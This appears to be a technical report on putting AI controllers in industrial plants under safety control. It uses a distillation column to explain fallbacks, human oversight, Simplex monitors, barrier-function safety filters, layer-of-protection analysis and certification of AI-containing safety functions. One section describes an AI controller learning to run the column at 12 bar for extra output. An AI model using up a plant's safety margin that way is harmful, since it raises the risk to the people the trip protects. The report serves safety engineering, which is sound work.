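Conventional control responds to changes, but switching to it can upset the column. Suppose the AI has held the base at 119 °C for an hour to save steam, while the idle temperature controller still has a setpoint of 120 °C. If that controller has been adding up the one-degree error, it has accumulated 60 degree-minutes. With an integral gain (Ki) of 0.05 tonnes an hour per degree-minute, it would add 3 tonnes of steam an hour as soon as it took over. Engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer, in which the idle controller tracks the actual steam flow so that it starts from the current value.

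Some plants have no adequate conventional controller to return to. At Yokkaichi, switching off the AI means going back to manual control, which works only as well as the operators' current skill and available time allow.

A full shutdown is a sensible default for the column if nobody can tell what state it is in, but it has to stop the feed as well as the steam. If the feed keeps flowing after the boiling stops, liquid builds up in the base. Recovering from a robot's halt can also take a lot of work. The University of York's *Handling change during operation* describes a robot that suspends all movement after an unexpected action. The time needed to restore the manufacturing cell varies considerably, depending on when the robot stopped.

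The best fallback therefore depends on the condition of the plant, and engineers have to choose it in advance. For the column, they might use conventional control while the pressure is below 10.5 bar, and stop the steam and feed if the pressure is higher or a critical reading is missing. Gill-Lakhowal notes that existing standards, safety functions and valves that move to a set position when power fails may already provide some of these fallbacks, but plants should check that they cover the AI's actions.

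A fallback can also give the operator more time. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes an autonomous vessel that performs a fallback manoeuvre between an alert and a human override. The researchers studied the handover in only five sessions. On the column, a fixed rule could halve the steam as soon as the cooling-water flow stopped. If the pressure then rose half as fast, the column would reach the trip after 12 minutes instead of six.

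Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing systems by withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the result with the approved plan. If engineers did this 200 times in a simulator without a failure, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1.5 per cent of such withdrawals would go wrong. Random tests in normal operation would rarely coincide with a cooling failure, so engineers would have to test that case separately.

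### How much safety a person adds

Relying on a person in the loop to make a system safe demands a great deal of that person. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the person is expected both to prevent unintended harm, as a pilot does, and to authorise consequential actions, a role familiar from debates about autonomous weapons. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that only appear to give people control, and calls for explicit tests of the reviewer's power. Instructors could simulate a cooling failure on the column without warning and time how long the operator takes to close the steam valve.

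Safety engineers already limit how much they rely on operators. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a plant can normally claim that an alarm and the operator's response reduce risk by a factor of up to 10. To claim more, it has to treat the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together as a safety instrumented system. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), by the safety consultancy exida, assumes that an operator succeeds 90 per cent of the time only with clear indications, proper training, constant monitoring and more than 20 minutes to act, whereas the column's operator has at most eight minutes.

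The equipment can fail too. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* calculates that ordinary control hardware alone fails on 4.5 per cent of demands. If the operator also fails 10 per cent of the time, the combination fails about 14 per cent of the time. Safety-rated hardware still fails on 2.4 per cent of demands, so even a perfect operator could not bring the total down to 1 per cent.

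Those who rely on a person in the loop can reply that the operator reduces how often the trip has to act, and was never expected to replace it. If the cooling failed once a year and the operator dealt with it six times out of seven, the trip would have to act only once in seven years. People can also help in situations nobody planned for. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that people are better at interpreting context and rethinking an unfamiliar problem, though they acknowledge that stress and information overload impair human judgement in a crisis.

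This reply is most persuasive when it treats approval as a stage in introducing AI. A practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) supports keeping a human in the loop in the energy industry at first, then "incrementally" releasing that person as confidence grows. Yokkaichi took this approach in its supervised trial.

Human oversight works better for some kinds of AI than for others. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, argues that people can oversee a narrow tool if they only have to judge whether its output makes sense in context. When general-purpose AI does the analysis, proper oversight requires the time and expertise that the AI was supposed to save. The column's controller produces two numbers that an experienced operator can judge. An agent that diagnoses faults is harder to oversee, because checking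 its diagnosis can mean repeating the work.

Confidence also builds faster for some tasks than for others. During a six-month trial with an adjustment every 15 minutes, operators could review more than 17,000 recommendations for routine running. If the plant trips twice a year, they would need 50 years to review 100 restarts. The plant could therefore stop requiring approval for routine setpoint changes after such a trial and still require it for every restart.

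## Safety systems that do not depend on the AI

Once operators stop approving every setpoint, something else must protect the column from a bad one. Usually, the AI optimises the process while conventional equipment, which the AI cannot alter, enforces the limits. ISO's *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers this arrangement, as well as using AI inside safety functions and to design them.

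According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), industrial processes typically need limits that hold at every time step, not just on average, and standard reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that they will.

### A trip from sensor to valve

Suppose the column's trip has three pressure sensors, each sending its reading to the safety controller as a current of 4 to 20 milliamps. A broken wire carries no current, so the controller can distinguish a broken wire from a low reading. The controller trips the column when at least two sensors read above 13 bar, so the trip still works if one sensor freezes, and a single false high reading does not shut the plant down.

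In normal operation, compressed air holds the steam shut-off valve open against a spring. To trip the column, the safety controller cuts the power to a small air valve, which releases the air and lets the spring close the shut-off valve. A power cut or a burst air line also closes it. HSE recommends this fail-safe principle. It also warns against assuming that an ordinary control valve can fully shut off a flow, which is another reason to give the trip its own valve.

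The main danger is a hidden fault, such as a shut-off valve that has stuck open. Suppose the trip develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, and technicians test it once a year. Each fault lasts about six months before a test reveals it, so the trip is out of action 1 per cent of the time:

probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval / 2 = 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01

### Correcting the AI before the trip acts

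A trip stops production, so a plant may add a runtime guard, which replaces an unsafe command with a safe one while the process keeps running. One well-known design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers originally used to test new controllers safely on critical equipment (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that is safe, and a monitor that switches control between them.

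On the column, the AI would be the high-performance controller, and the safe controller could be a fixed rule that closes the steam valve. The monitor must switch to that rule early enough to prevent a trip at 13 bar. If it checks the pressure once a minute and the pressure keeps rising for 40 seconds after the valve closes, up to 100 seconds can pass between the pressure crossing the monitor's threshold and the rise stopping. At half a bar a minute, the pressure would climb 0.83 bar, so the threshold must be below about 12.2 bar.

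The monitor can also return control to the AI once the process is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. Engineers might first require the column to stay below 10.5 bar for half an hour, because otherwise control could switch between the two controllers every few minutes.

Simplex lets engineers concentrate their checks on the simple parts. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought that applies most of the verification to the monitor, the backup controller and the switching logic. The AI remains unverified, but it has control only while the monitor allows it. The backup can be more capable than a rule that closes a valve. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes a guard that accepts a learned controller's action only if it meets set stability and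 safety conditions. Otherwise, a model predictive controller or another stabilising controller takes over.

A safety filter makes smaller corrections. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the mathematics and demonstrated it on cruise control and lane keeping in cars. At each step, the filter solves a constrained optimisation:

choose u to minimise ½(u − u_AI)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

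Here u_AI is the AI's command and u is the command that the filter sends on. The barrier function h measures the distance to the limit and is positive while the process is safe. The constant α sets how fast the process may approach the limit, and this permitted speed falls to zero at the limit. The filter passes on the AI's command unchanged if it meets the condition, and otherwise sends the closest command that does.

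For the column, suppose the filter's limit is 12 bar, one bar below the trip, so h = 12 − pressure. Suppose also that the pressure rises by 0.05 bar a minute for each tonne an hour of steam beyond what the condenser can handle, which is normally 10 tonnes. With α at 0.05 per minute, the condition becomes:

steam ≤ condenser capacity + (12 − pressure)

| Pressure | Condenser capacity | AI's command | Command after the filter |
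|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bar | 10 tonnes an hour | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 11.5 bar | 10 | 10.8 | 10.5 |
| 12 bar | 10 | 10.8 | 10 |
| 11.5 bar | 0 (cooling has failed) | 10.8 | 0.5 |

The result in the last row depends on the filter detecting that the cooling has failed. If the filter still uses a capacity of 10 tonnes, it sends 10.5 tonnes of steam to a column that cannot condense any vapour, and the trip has to act about three minutes later. The filter must also be able to cut the steam below the AI's lower limit of 9 tonnes. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) identifies the main difficulties in using such filters as finding a workable barrier function and respecting the actuators' limits.

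A filter that works as designed can still leave a process in an undesirable state. *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets* (2021) shows, in simulations of obstacle avoidance, that filters can create stable resting points where the system gets stuck. If the column's AI keeps commanding 10.8 tonnes of steam, the pressure levels off at 12 bar, which is within the filter's limit but much closer to the trip than the normal 10 bar.

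### How an AI controller can use up a safety margin

Running closer to the trip matters because the trip itself sometimes fails:

hazardous events per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

Suppose the column's trip is needed once every ten years and fails 1 per cent of the times it is needed. The column then reaches its design pressure 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years.

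Suppose the AI learns that the column can process more feed at 12 bar. This is plausible because vapour condenses at a higher temperature under higher pressure, so the same cooling water can condense more of it. Upsets that raise the pressure by 3 bar happen once in ten years, but upsets of 1 bar happen once a year. At 12 bar, the 1 bar upsets also reach the trip pressure.

| | Column at 10 bar | Column at 12 bar |
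|---|---|---|
| Demands on the trip | 1 in 10 years | 1 a year |
| Trip's probability of failure | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hazardous events | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100 years |
| Chance of at least one in 30 years | 3% | 26% |

The AI has not changed the safety system, and the trip is as reliable as before, but this uncertified controller has removed nine-tenths of the plant's protection. HSE says that even control systems with no safety role should not place demands on the protective system that its designers did not anticipate. If the trip faced more than one demand a year, it would also leave the low-demand category, and engineers would have to assess it by its dangerous failures per hour instead.

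The plant could make up for the extra demands by installing a trip ten times as reliable or by testing the existing one more often. HSE's rule of thumb is to set the test interval at about a tenth of the time between demands, which here means testing every five weeks instead of every year. By the formula for hidden faults, this would cut the probability of failure to 0.001 and restore the original risk. But each full test closes the steam valve, and testing helps only with faults that a test can reveal. It may be cheaper to forbid the AI to run the column at 12 bar and give up the extra output.

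AI can also reduce the number of demands on the safety system. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* compared several ways of running a simulated chemical plant through the same 39 disturbances. The plant tripped 15 times under basic control with its advanced functions switched off, and between zero and two times under each of the four language-model supervisors. Under conventional control with all its functions on, the plant had no trips, ran slightly closer to the pressure limit than under the main AI supervisor, and made about 12 per cent more product. The AI's benefit therefore depends on how good the existing control is, and the extra product shows why a plant might want to run close to a limit.

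It takes many years of operation to show that demands on the safety system are rare. Engineers would need about 30 years without a demand to be 95 per cent confident that demands occur no more than once in ten years on average. Even if the AI at Yokkaichi had caused no demands in its first four years, that record would still be compatible with an average of three every four years. Near misses provide evidence sooner. On the column, engineers could count how often the pressure comes within half a bar of the trip pressure, before and after the AI takes over.

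### Which protections count

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often an accident will happen despite the protections against it. Analysts multiply the frequency of the cause by each protection's probability of failure, then compare the result with the frequency the plant owner will tolerate. The calculation is valid only if the protections fail independently.

Suppose the column's cooling fails once in ten years. An analyst might want to count the trip, the AI (which may cut the steam) and the operator (who may respond to the alarm) as safeguards. The AI and the operator each supposedly fail 10 per cent of the time.

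| Protections counted | Calculated frequency of reaching design pressure |
|---|---|
| Trip only | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Trip and operator | 1 in 10,000 years |
| Trip, operator and AI, assumed independent | 1 in 100,000 years |
| Trip, operator and AI, with a shared pressure reading | About 1 in 19,000 years |

The last row assumes that half of the AI's failures and half of the operator's come from the same faulty pressure reading. Both then fail together about 5.3 per cent of the time, instead of the 1 per cent given by multiplying their failure rates. A server crash can also remove both protections at once if the operator monitors the column on a display that runs on the AI's server.

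For this column, only the first row is defensible, because the operator has too little time and HSE does not count a control system as protection. The process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems is somewhat less strict. According to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, it allows the ordinary control system to reduce the calculated risk by a factor of at most 10, limits how often the system can appear in one accident scenario, and requires independence. A DCS controller on hot standby, ready to take over if the main one fails, does not count as redundancy.

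Whether an alarm counts as a protection layer also depends on what caused the upset. Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* advises counting an alarm only if it shares no sensors, valves, networks or input cards with the equipment that caused the upset. The cause also must not be an operator error, because the same operator would have to correct it. For example, if the column's operator sets the AI's limits too wide, the analysis should not count that operator's response to the resulting alarm.

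Companies have applied such rules very differently. AIChE's *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), a talk at a process safety conference, reported that some companies did not count alarms as reducing risk, while others let them reduce the calculated risk by a factor of up to 100, so two companies could calculate very different risks for the same column.

In *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) examined seven real safety analyses of fuel tanks in detail. Some handled links between causes and protections inconsistently, and some split a cause into several steps and treated the steps as independent, which can make an accident seem far less likely than it is. Only one included a test of how much the result changed when an assumption changed. An AI controller makes this kind of analysis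 harder because it reads many sensors and can link parts of the plant that used to run separately.

### Where separation fails

British regulators commissioned that review after the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005. A petrol tank there overflowed after its level gauge stuck, and the alarms that relied on the gauge did not sound. JRC, the European Commission's research centre, notes that safety alarms ran on the ordinary control system. The company that installed and maintained a separate overfill device did not understand that the device's design was unsuitable as independent protection. The depot had no working protection that was independent of the gauge, although it appeared to have several protections.

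New AI designs can share sensors in the same way. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents an AI system that forecasts how hydrogen will spread if it leaks while a ship is refuelling. The forecast gives operators a chance to act before the automatic emergency shutdown, which triggers when there is enough hydrogen in the air to burn. A conventional safety controller runs the shutdown, and the AI cannot interfere with it, but both use the same hydrogen sensors. If the sensors read too low, the forecast will understate the danger and the shutdown may come too late. Separate sensors would prevent this and let the plant compare the two sets of readings, a check that HSE recommends.

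Separation also cannot correct limits that engineers set for an older way of operating. If the column runs at 12 bar and its cooling fails, it reaches the trip in two minutes instead of six, and the design pressure in six minutes instead of ten. The high-pressure alarm at 11 bar would sound constantly, and raising it above 12 bar would leave the operator less than two minutes before the trip.

A badly placed limit can also make a safety system block normal operation. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) tested a language model that proposed purity targets for a simulated distillation column, with a rule-based gate to block unsafe ones. Of the gate's 590 interventions, 534 happened because the column's normal purity target lay exactly on one of the safety limits. Under one set of operating conditions, all 50 runs ended at the first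 step because the gate rejected the normal target. Engineers therefore need to choose targets and limits together.

Some hazards have no trip. Suppose the column's AI cuts the steam to 9 tonnes an hour to save energy while the feed increases. Less liquid boils off than flows in, so the base slowly fills. The pressure stays at 10 bar, so the pressure trip will not respond. The original safety analysis may not have called for a trip on high liquid level, because an operator adjusting the column every 15 minutes would probably have noticed the level rising.

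The checks in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy* also failed to catch slow changes in liquid level. Three of the 156 runs with an AI supervisor ended in a trip, all because one vessel became too full or too empty. In one of them, the plant would have recovered if the AI had done nothing. Every action the AI took in these three runs had passed the checks, which mostly covered the next six hours and assessed one action at a time. The level went out of range only after 12 to 22 hours and several actions. The simulated plant had an interlock for this hazard, but a real plant might not. Before connecting an AI controller, a plant therefore needs to repeat its hazard analysis for everything the AI can do within its limits, including actions that no operator has ever taken.

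### A robot that cannot have its power cut

When the column trips, a spring holds the steam valve closed, so the column stays in a safe state without power or software. A walking robot has no such state, because cutting its power makes it fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem at Siemens, where a Unitree G1 humanoid carried small cubes along a conveyor in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, a set of beams that detects anyone passing through, guarded the open side. When a person broke a beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety PLC sent the robot a wireless stop command. The robot then had to stop and keep its balance.

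Engineers can assess the sensors and the safety PLC by established methods. In a comparable Siemens system for ordinary machinery, the final step is carried out by a pair of heavy-duty switches that cut the power. The switches fail dangerously about 1.45 times in a billion hours, or roughly once in 79,000 years. In the humanoid, the robot's balancing software replaces the switches, and nobody has established how often that software fails. The computer on the robot that receives the stop command isn't safety-rated either. If the balancing software is a learned policy, the safety function includes AI.

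Stopping suddenly can also make the robot fall. With both feet on the ground it can slow down quickly, but in the middle of a step it usually has to put its foot down first. Ding and colleagues measured the robot's stopping times at 0.3 to 1 second and calculated a worst-case response of about 1.1 seconds for the whole system, most of it in the part that nobody can yet certify.

The response time determines how far from the hazard the light curtain has to stand:

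distance = approach speed × response time + an allowance for reaching through the beams

The machinery standard assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, so 1.1 seconds requires a separation of at least 1.76 metres. That distance is longer than the shorter side of the work area, and the robot may also be walking towards the person.

The team also interrupted communications in 12 trials, by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna or a cable, or stopping the safety PLC. The robot came to a stable standstill every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. With only 12 trials, however, the failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ding and colleagues left reliability tests and a full set of stopping distances to later work, and do not claim that the complete robot system meets any safety integrity level. In the meantime, they recommend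 limiting walking speed so that the robot can recover its balance, and using physical measures to protect people if it falls.

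## Certifying safety functions that contain AI

The Siemens humanoid relies on its balancing software to stop safely, so nobody can certify the stop without assessing that software. The distillation column avoids this problem because its trip contains no AI. But suppose the plant's engineers wanted a trip that used a trained model to monitor the column's pressure, temperatures and cooling-water flow, and shut off the steam as soon as it detected a cooling failure. It might act at 10.5 bar instead of 13, leaving nine minutes instead of four before the column reached its design pressure. A simple flow switch could do the same when the pump stops, but the model might also detect failures that no single sensor reveals, such as dirt building up in the condenser.

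### What a certificate rests on

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic equipment that performs safety functions. Other standards, including the one for the process industry, build on it. The IEC publishes the standard but does not certify anything. Independent certification bodies assess products against it, and EU law requires outside assessment in some cases.

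The work starts with a hazard analysis. The column needs its trip once in ten years, so if the plant owner will tolerate the column reaching its design pressure once in 1,000 years, the trip may fail on no more than one demand in 100. IEC 61508 gives methods for working out the required integrity level, but does not prescribe one for distillation columns or any other equipment. A failure probability of 0.01 lies on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

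Engineers then add up the hardware's failure probabilities. For the column's existing trip, these might be 0.001 for the sensors, 0.0005 for the safety controller and 0.0085 for the valve, for a total of 0.01. Most of the risk comes from the valve, and a better algorithm cannot make it less likely to stick.

Design errors cause what engineers call systematic failures, which have a specific cause and recur until someone changes the design, the manufacturing or the procedures. If a programmer sets the trip to 31 bar instead of 13, it fails every time the pressure peaks between those values. The IEC accepts that the probability of such failures generally cannot be calculated. Instead, the standard sets requirements for specifying, designing, testing and modifying the system, which get stricter as the integrity level rises. A developer who meets all of them may claim that the safety function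 achieves its target.

This last step matters a great deal for AI. Certification of conventional safety software depends largely on how people developed the software, and the standard's required methods come from industrial experience and judgement.

### Where a trained model does not fit

The existing trip's specification is one sentence: close the steam valve when at least two of three sensors read above 13 bar. A tester can tell whether any response is right. The specification "recognise a cooling failure" is much vaguer. The engineers would convey most of what they mean through examples, and the model would have to generalise from them.

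*Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report on functional safety, separates a model's program from its parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Engineers can check the program with existing methods because it is ordinary software that multiplies and adds. The parameters determine when the column trips, so a correctly written program can still be dangerous if its parameters are wrong. In a neural network, the parameters are often too complex for anyone to analyse.

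Training data is another problem because failures are rare in it. If the column's archive holds one reading a minute for ten years, it has about 5.3 million readings, and a single cooling failure accounts for ten of them. ISO/IEC warns that training can overemphasise common conditions and overlook extreme but critical ones. Engineers can add simulated failures to the data, but somebody then has to justify how many to add and which ones.

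There is also no accepted failure model for AI. Reliability engineers know roughly how often a valve sticks, because valves of the same type fail at random over many years in many plants. A trained model doesn't wear out. If it gives a wrong output for a certain combination of pressure and flow today, it will usually do the same next year. Its errors are systematic failures, but they look random because nobody knows in advance which combinations will cause them. Electrical noise or a hardware fault can cause further errors, since a small change in the input sometimes produces a large change in the output.

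Finally, both the plant and the model change. *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unchanged adoption of TR 5469, gives examples of two kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs no longer resemble the training data, for instance because technicians have fitted a replacement sensor with a different voltage offset. In concept drift, the right answer changes although the inputs look the same. For example, a model that judges how close a worker may come to a machine will be wrong if someone speeds the machine up.

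Retraining may correct the drift, but it creates a new problem for the certificate. When engineers change a line of conventional code, they can work out which functions the change affects and focus their tests there. Retraining can change thousands of parameters at once, and a model that improves on blocked condensers may get worse on pump failures.

According to Myklebust and colleagues, a safety function with AI needs life-cycle steps that existing functional safety standards do not cover, including preparing the data, training the model, monitoring it for drift and deciding when to retrain. Flehmig proposes a design in which one component monitors the model, a person supervises, and a separate component retrains the model offline. Engineers verify the new version before it replaces the old one. This keeps unverified versions out of the plant, but each new version still needs its own safety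 evidence.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts AI into levels according to how it can affect safety. The levels cover AI inside safety functions, AI with conventional safety functions around it, and AI development tools. The table lists these levels with illustrative examples.

| Usage level | What the AI does | On the column |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | Decides when to trip |
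| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions | Checks the pressure sensors for faults |
| B1 | Helps develop a safety function that can decide automatically | Generates the trip's program |
| B2 | Helps develop a safety function that cannot decide automatically | Helps design a pressure display for the operator |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Changes how often the trip has to act |
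| D | Stays outside and cannot affect the safety function, because of separation and limits | Forecasts steam use on an isolated server |

The text's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The column's AI controller does that if it can run the column at 12 bar. The controller does not belong at level D if it can bring the pressure close to the limit, even though it has no connection to the trip.

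Under the scheme, only AI at level D may keep learning while it runs. At every other level, developers have to finish training the model and freeze it before it runs.

The second part of the scheme is a technology class, which depends on whether engineers know how to show that the AI has the properties needed for safety.

**Class I** covers AI that developers can build and review fully under existing functional safety standards. For example, engineers might fit a straight line to the column's data and get pressure = 10 + 0.2 × (temperature − 120). A trip at 13 bar then corresponds to 135 °C. The formula comes from data, but engineers can compare its two constants with the known physics of boiling and check every result it can give.

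**Class II** applies to AI when existing standards cover it only partly and extra methods can cover the rest. An example might be a small neural network that estimates the condenser's capacity from four measurements. Dividing each measurement's range into 20 steps gives 160,000 combinations, and a computer can test them all. Engineers would also need to show that the output cannot jump between the tested points, and add a check that rejects measurements outside the tested range.

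**Class III** covers AI for which no known methods are sufficient. A large vision-language model that processes camera images of a robot cell and reports in words whether a worker is in danger would probably belong here. Nobody can list every scene it might encounter or reliably explain why it classified a particular scene as safe.

These examples are illustrative, since TR 5469 does not assign whole products to classes. Deep neural networks are likely to be class II or III, depending on what their developers can show. One product can contain parts from several classes, such as class I software libraries running a class III model.

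Combining level and class gives the following result:

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus extra requirements | No sufficient method known in 2024 |
| Level D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The column's reinforcement-learning controller performs no safety function, but if nobody can analyse its policy and it can raise the number of demands on the trip, it still falls into the cell with no known method. The plant's best option is to limit the controller so tightly that it cannot change the demand rate, which would move it to level D. A pressure ceiling of 10.5 bar, enforced by the DCS, might achieve this if engineers can show that the ceiling holds.

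TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs developers without binding them. It also observes that some functional safety standards expressly forbid AI.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. IEC circulated a draft of the third in February 2025, and its general part, Part 1, adopts the three classes from TR 5469. In that draft, the standard applies in full to class I, and to class II only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III is not on this list and appears only in a note, which allows an integrity level for the hardware that runs class I, II or III software.

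The IEC draft of Part 3, on software, applies to software of classes II and III as well as class I. It contains no AI requirements of its own and refers readers to outside guidance, including TR 5469 and TS 22440. A developer with a class III model could therefore read Part 3 as covering the model and Part 1 as excluding it. But neither Part 3 nor TR 5469 offers a sufficient method for class III, so the developer could hardly treat Part 3 as permission.

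Voting on the final text of both parts closed on 13 November 2026. After that date, IEC still listed the edition as in development and gave no result. Its summary of the final Part 1 keeps the clarification about AI classes and refers to external guidance, but does not include the wording on class II or III, so the 2025 wording may not have survived. The final Part 3 will also have a separate annex on "data driven systems". That name could mislead AI developers, because in the 2025 draft the annex covered systems that engineers configure through parameters, and its headings did not mention training.

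The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains in force.

TS 22440 is meant to turn the ideas of TR 5469 into requirements. BSI, the British standards body, describes a joint working group of AI specialists and functional safety specialists behind it. The series has three parts, at different stages:

- **Part 1, requirements.** DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry from the German standards institute, lists it as a project that began in February 2025.
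- **Part 2, guidance.** DIN lists this as a project with the same starting date.
- **Part 3, examples of application.** The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* Part 3 closed in April 2026.

If the third edition keeps its draft wording and comes out before Part 1 of TS 22440, developers of class II systems will have a standard that depends on unpublished requirements. Certification bodies could still assess these systems case by case, but two bodies might ask for different evidence. Myklebust and colleagues expected certification bodies to require technical reports and specifications as well as full standards, so even a formally voluntary document can become a condition for a certificate.

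### How long the testing takes

If developers have no accepted process to rely on, they might try to prove a model's reliability by running it. Suppose a safety function has a constant rate of dangerous failures, λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without one is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than λ, developers need enough failure-free hours to bring this probability down to 5 per cent:

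e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

The weakest SIL 1 limit for a function in continuous use is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Showing that a function meets it takes 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, without a failure.

| Level | Weakest limit: one dangerous failure in | Failure-free time, one unit | With 100 identical units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 100,000 hours | 34 years | 4 months |
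| SIL 2 | 1 million hours | 340 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 3 | 10 million hours | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| SIL 4 | 100 million hours | 34,000 years | 340 years |

A single failure during the SIL 1 test would raise the required time from 34 years to about 54. If developers retrained the model in response, the new model would start with no failure-free hours.

Running a hundred units at once can shorten the test, but only if they all use the same version in conditions that represent its later use. Tests of humanoids carrying cubes across dry floors, for example, provide little evidence of how one would stop on an oily floor.

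For a function that rarely has to act, such as the column's trip, the number of demands matters more than hours of operation. By a similar calculation, developers need about 30 demands without a failure to support a failure probability of 0.1 per demand, about 300 for 0.01 and about 3,000 for 0.001. If real upsets occur once in ten years, one column would take 3,000 years to produce 300 demands, while a test bench or simulator could produce them in days.

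Developers of conventional software do not run a SIL 3 safety controller for 3,400 years before selling it either. Under the standard, they can follow a required process instead of measuring the rate of design errors. AI carries a heavier testing burden because certification bodies accept no equivalent process for trained models. Methods that made models easier to specify and analyse would therefore help more than a larger test fleet.

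### What simulation, redundancy and safety cases can add

Simulation lets engineers test rare events many times. They could run 3,000 cooling failures with different feed rates, sensor faults and starting pressures, including cases too dangerous to try on the real column. If the model failed in any of them, the engineers would discover a weakness without risking the column.

A result with no failures is harder to interpret. Suppose the model passes every simulated test, but the simulator represents only 95 per cent of the upsets that occur in the real plant. If the model fails on all of the remaining 5 per cent, its real failure probability is 0.05, which is within SIL 1 but far from SIL 2. Running 30,000 simulations instead of 3,000 would not change this figure. Engineers also need to simulate different faults, because variations of the same pump failure are not independent tests.

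Using several models for the same job also adds less protection than it seems to, because they can make the same mistakes. Suppose two models can each trip the column, and each misses 1 per cent of dangerous upsets. If their mistakes are independent, both miss one upset in 10,000. If a tenth of each model's mistakes come from the same gap in the training data, both miss about one in 900. Using two different kinds of neural network doesn't close a gap in the data they share. TR 5469 recognises ensembles of models as a way to improve robustness, but cites research in which diversity did not always protect them against deliberately misleading inputs. A conventional pressure trip makes a better second channel because it doesn't learn from the data.

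A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Myklebust and colleagues compare it to arguing in court, and recommend it for AI because it can cover matters outside the existing standards. TR 5469 provides a possible structure for the safety case. Developers divide the AI into three stages (data collection, learning and operation), decide which properties each stage needs, choose methods to check those properties, and set criteria for accepting the results.

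For the AI trip, one claim might be that the model recognises at least 99 per cent of cooling failures. The evidence could be 300 bench tests without a miss. A reviewer would look for a defeater, a reason the claim could be false despite the evidence. For example, the flow sensor may have worked in all 300 tests, but a real pump failure might follow an electrical fault that also freezes the sensor's reading. The developers would have to test that case or add a sensor on a different power supply.

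The argument makes gaps visible and may show that the plant needs a narrower claim, such as one limited to using the model at normal feed rates. It cannot replace missing evidence. Without agreed criteria, reviewers may also approve a persuasive document because they don't know which defeaters to look for.

### What a certificate for an AI product covers

The certificate for a product described as "AI with SIL 2" could cover quite different things. For example, the IEC draft's note on hardware explains that a computer can have an integrity level for its processors, memory and fault detection while it runs a model that has none. That certificate supports the claim that the computer carries out the model's calculations correctly, or detects that it has failed to, but not a claim that the model recognises cooling failures.

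Suppliers have good reason to seek hardware certificates because customers can use the same computer for many purposes. Suppliers also help write the standards. Myklebust and colleagues reported in 2024 that the chip company NVIDIA led the group behind TR 5469, and that NVIDIA and Siemens led work on IEC 61508. Both companies have expertise needed to write the standards, and both have products that the standards affect.

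A certificate may also apply to conventional protection around the AI. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture that the German research institute developed for Hitachi to allow AI-based controls in industrial robots. Such robots could adjust to variations in materials that a fixed program cannot handle. This architecture is a design for using AI safely, not a certificate for the AI.

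The most demanding certificate would cover the whole safety function, including the model's decisions. IEC's draft allows developers to apply the standard to part of a safety function, but that part does not get a final integrity level on its own. For the AI trip, a plant owner would therefore need to check whether the certificate names the model's version, the range of operating conditions and the sensors the model depends on. The certificate should also state what happens after retraining. If it covers only version 3 of the model with clean sensor readings at feed rates of up to 50 tonnes an hour, it gives no assurance for version 4 or for 60 tonnes an hour.

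### How nuclear regulators approach it

Nuclear regulators start from the consequences of a failure. Two of the questions in Lee and White's paper are how severe a failure could be and whether people can verify the output in time. An AI trip would do badly on both, because its failure could be severe and automatic trips exist because people may not have time to act.

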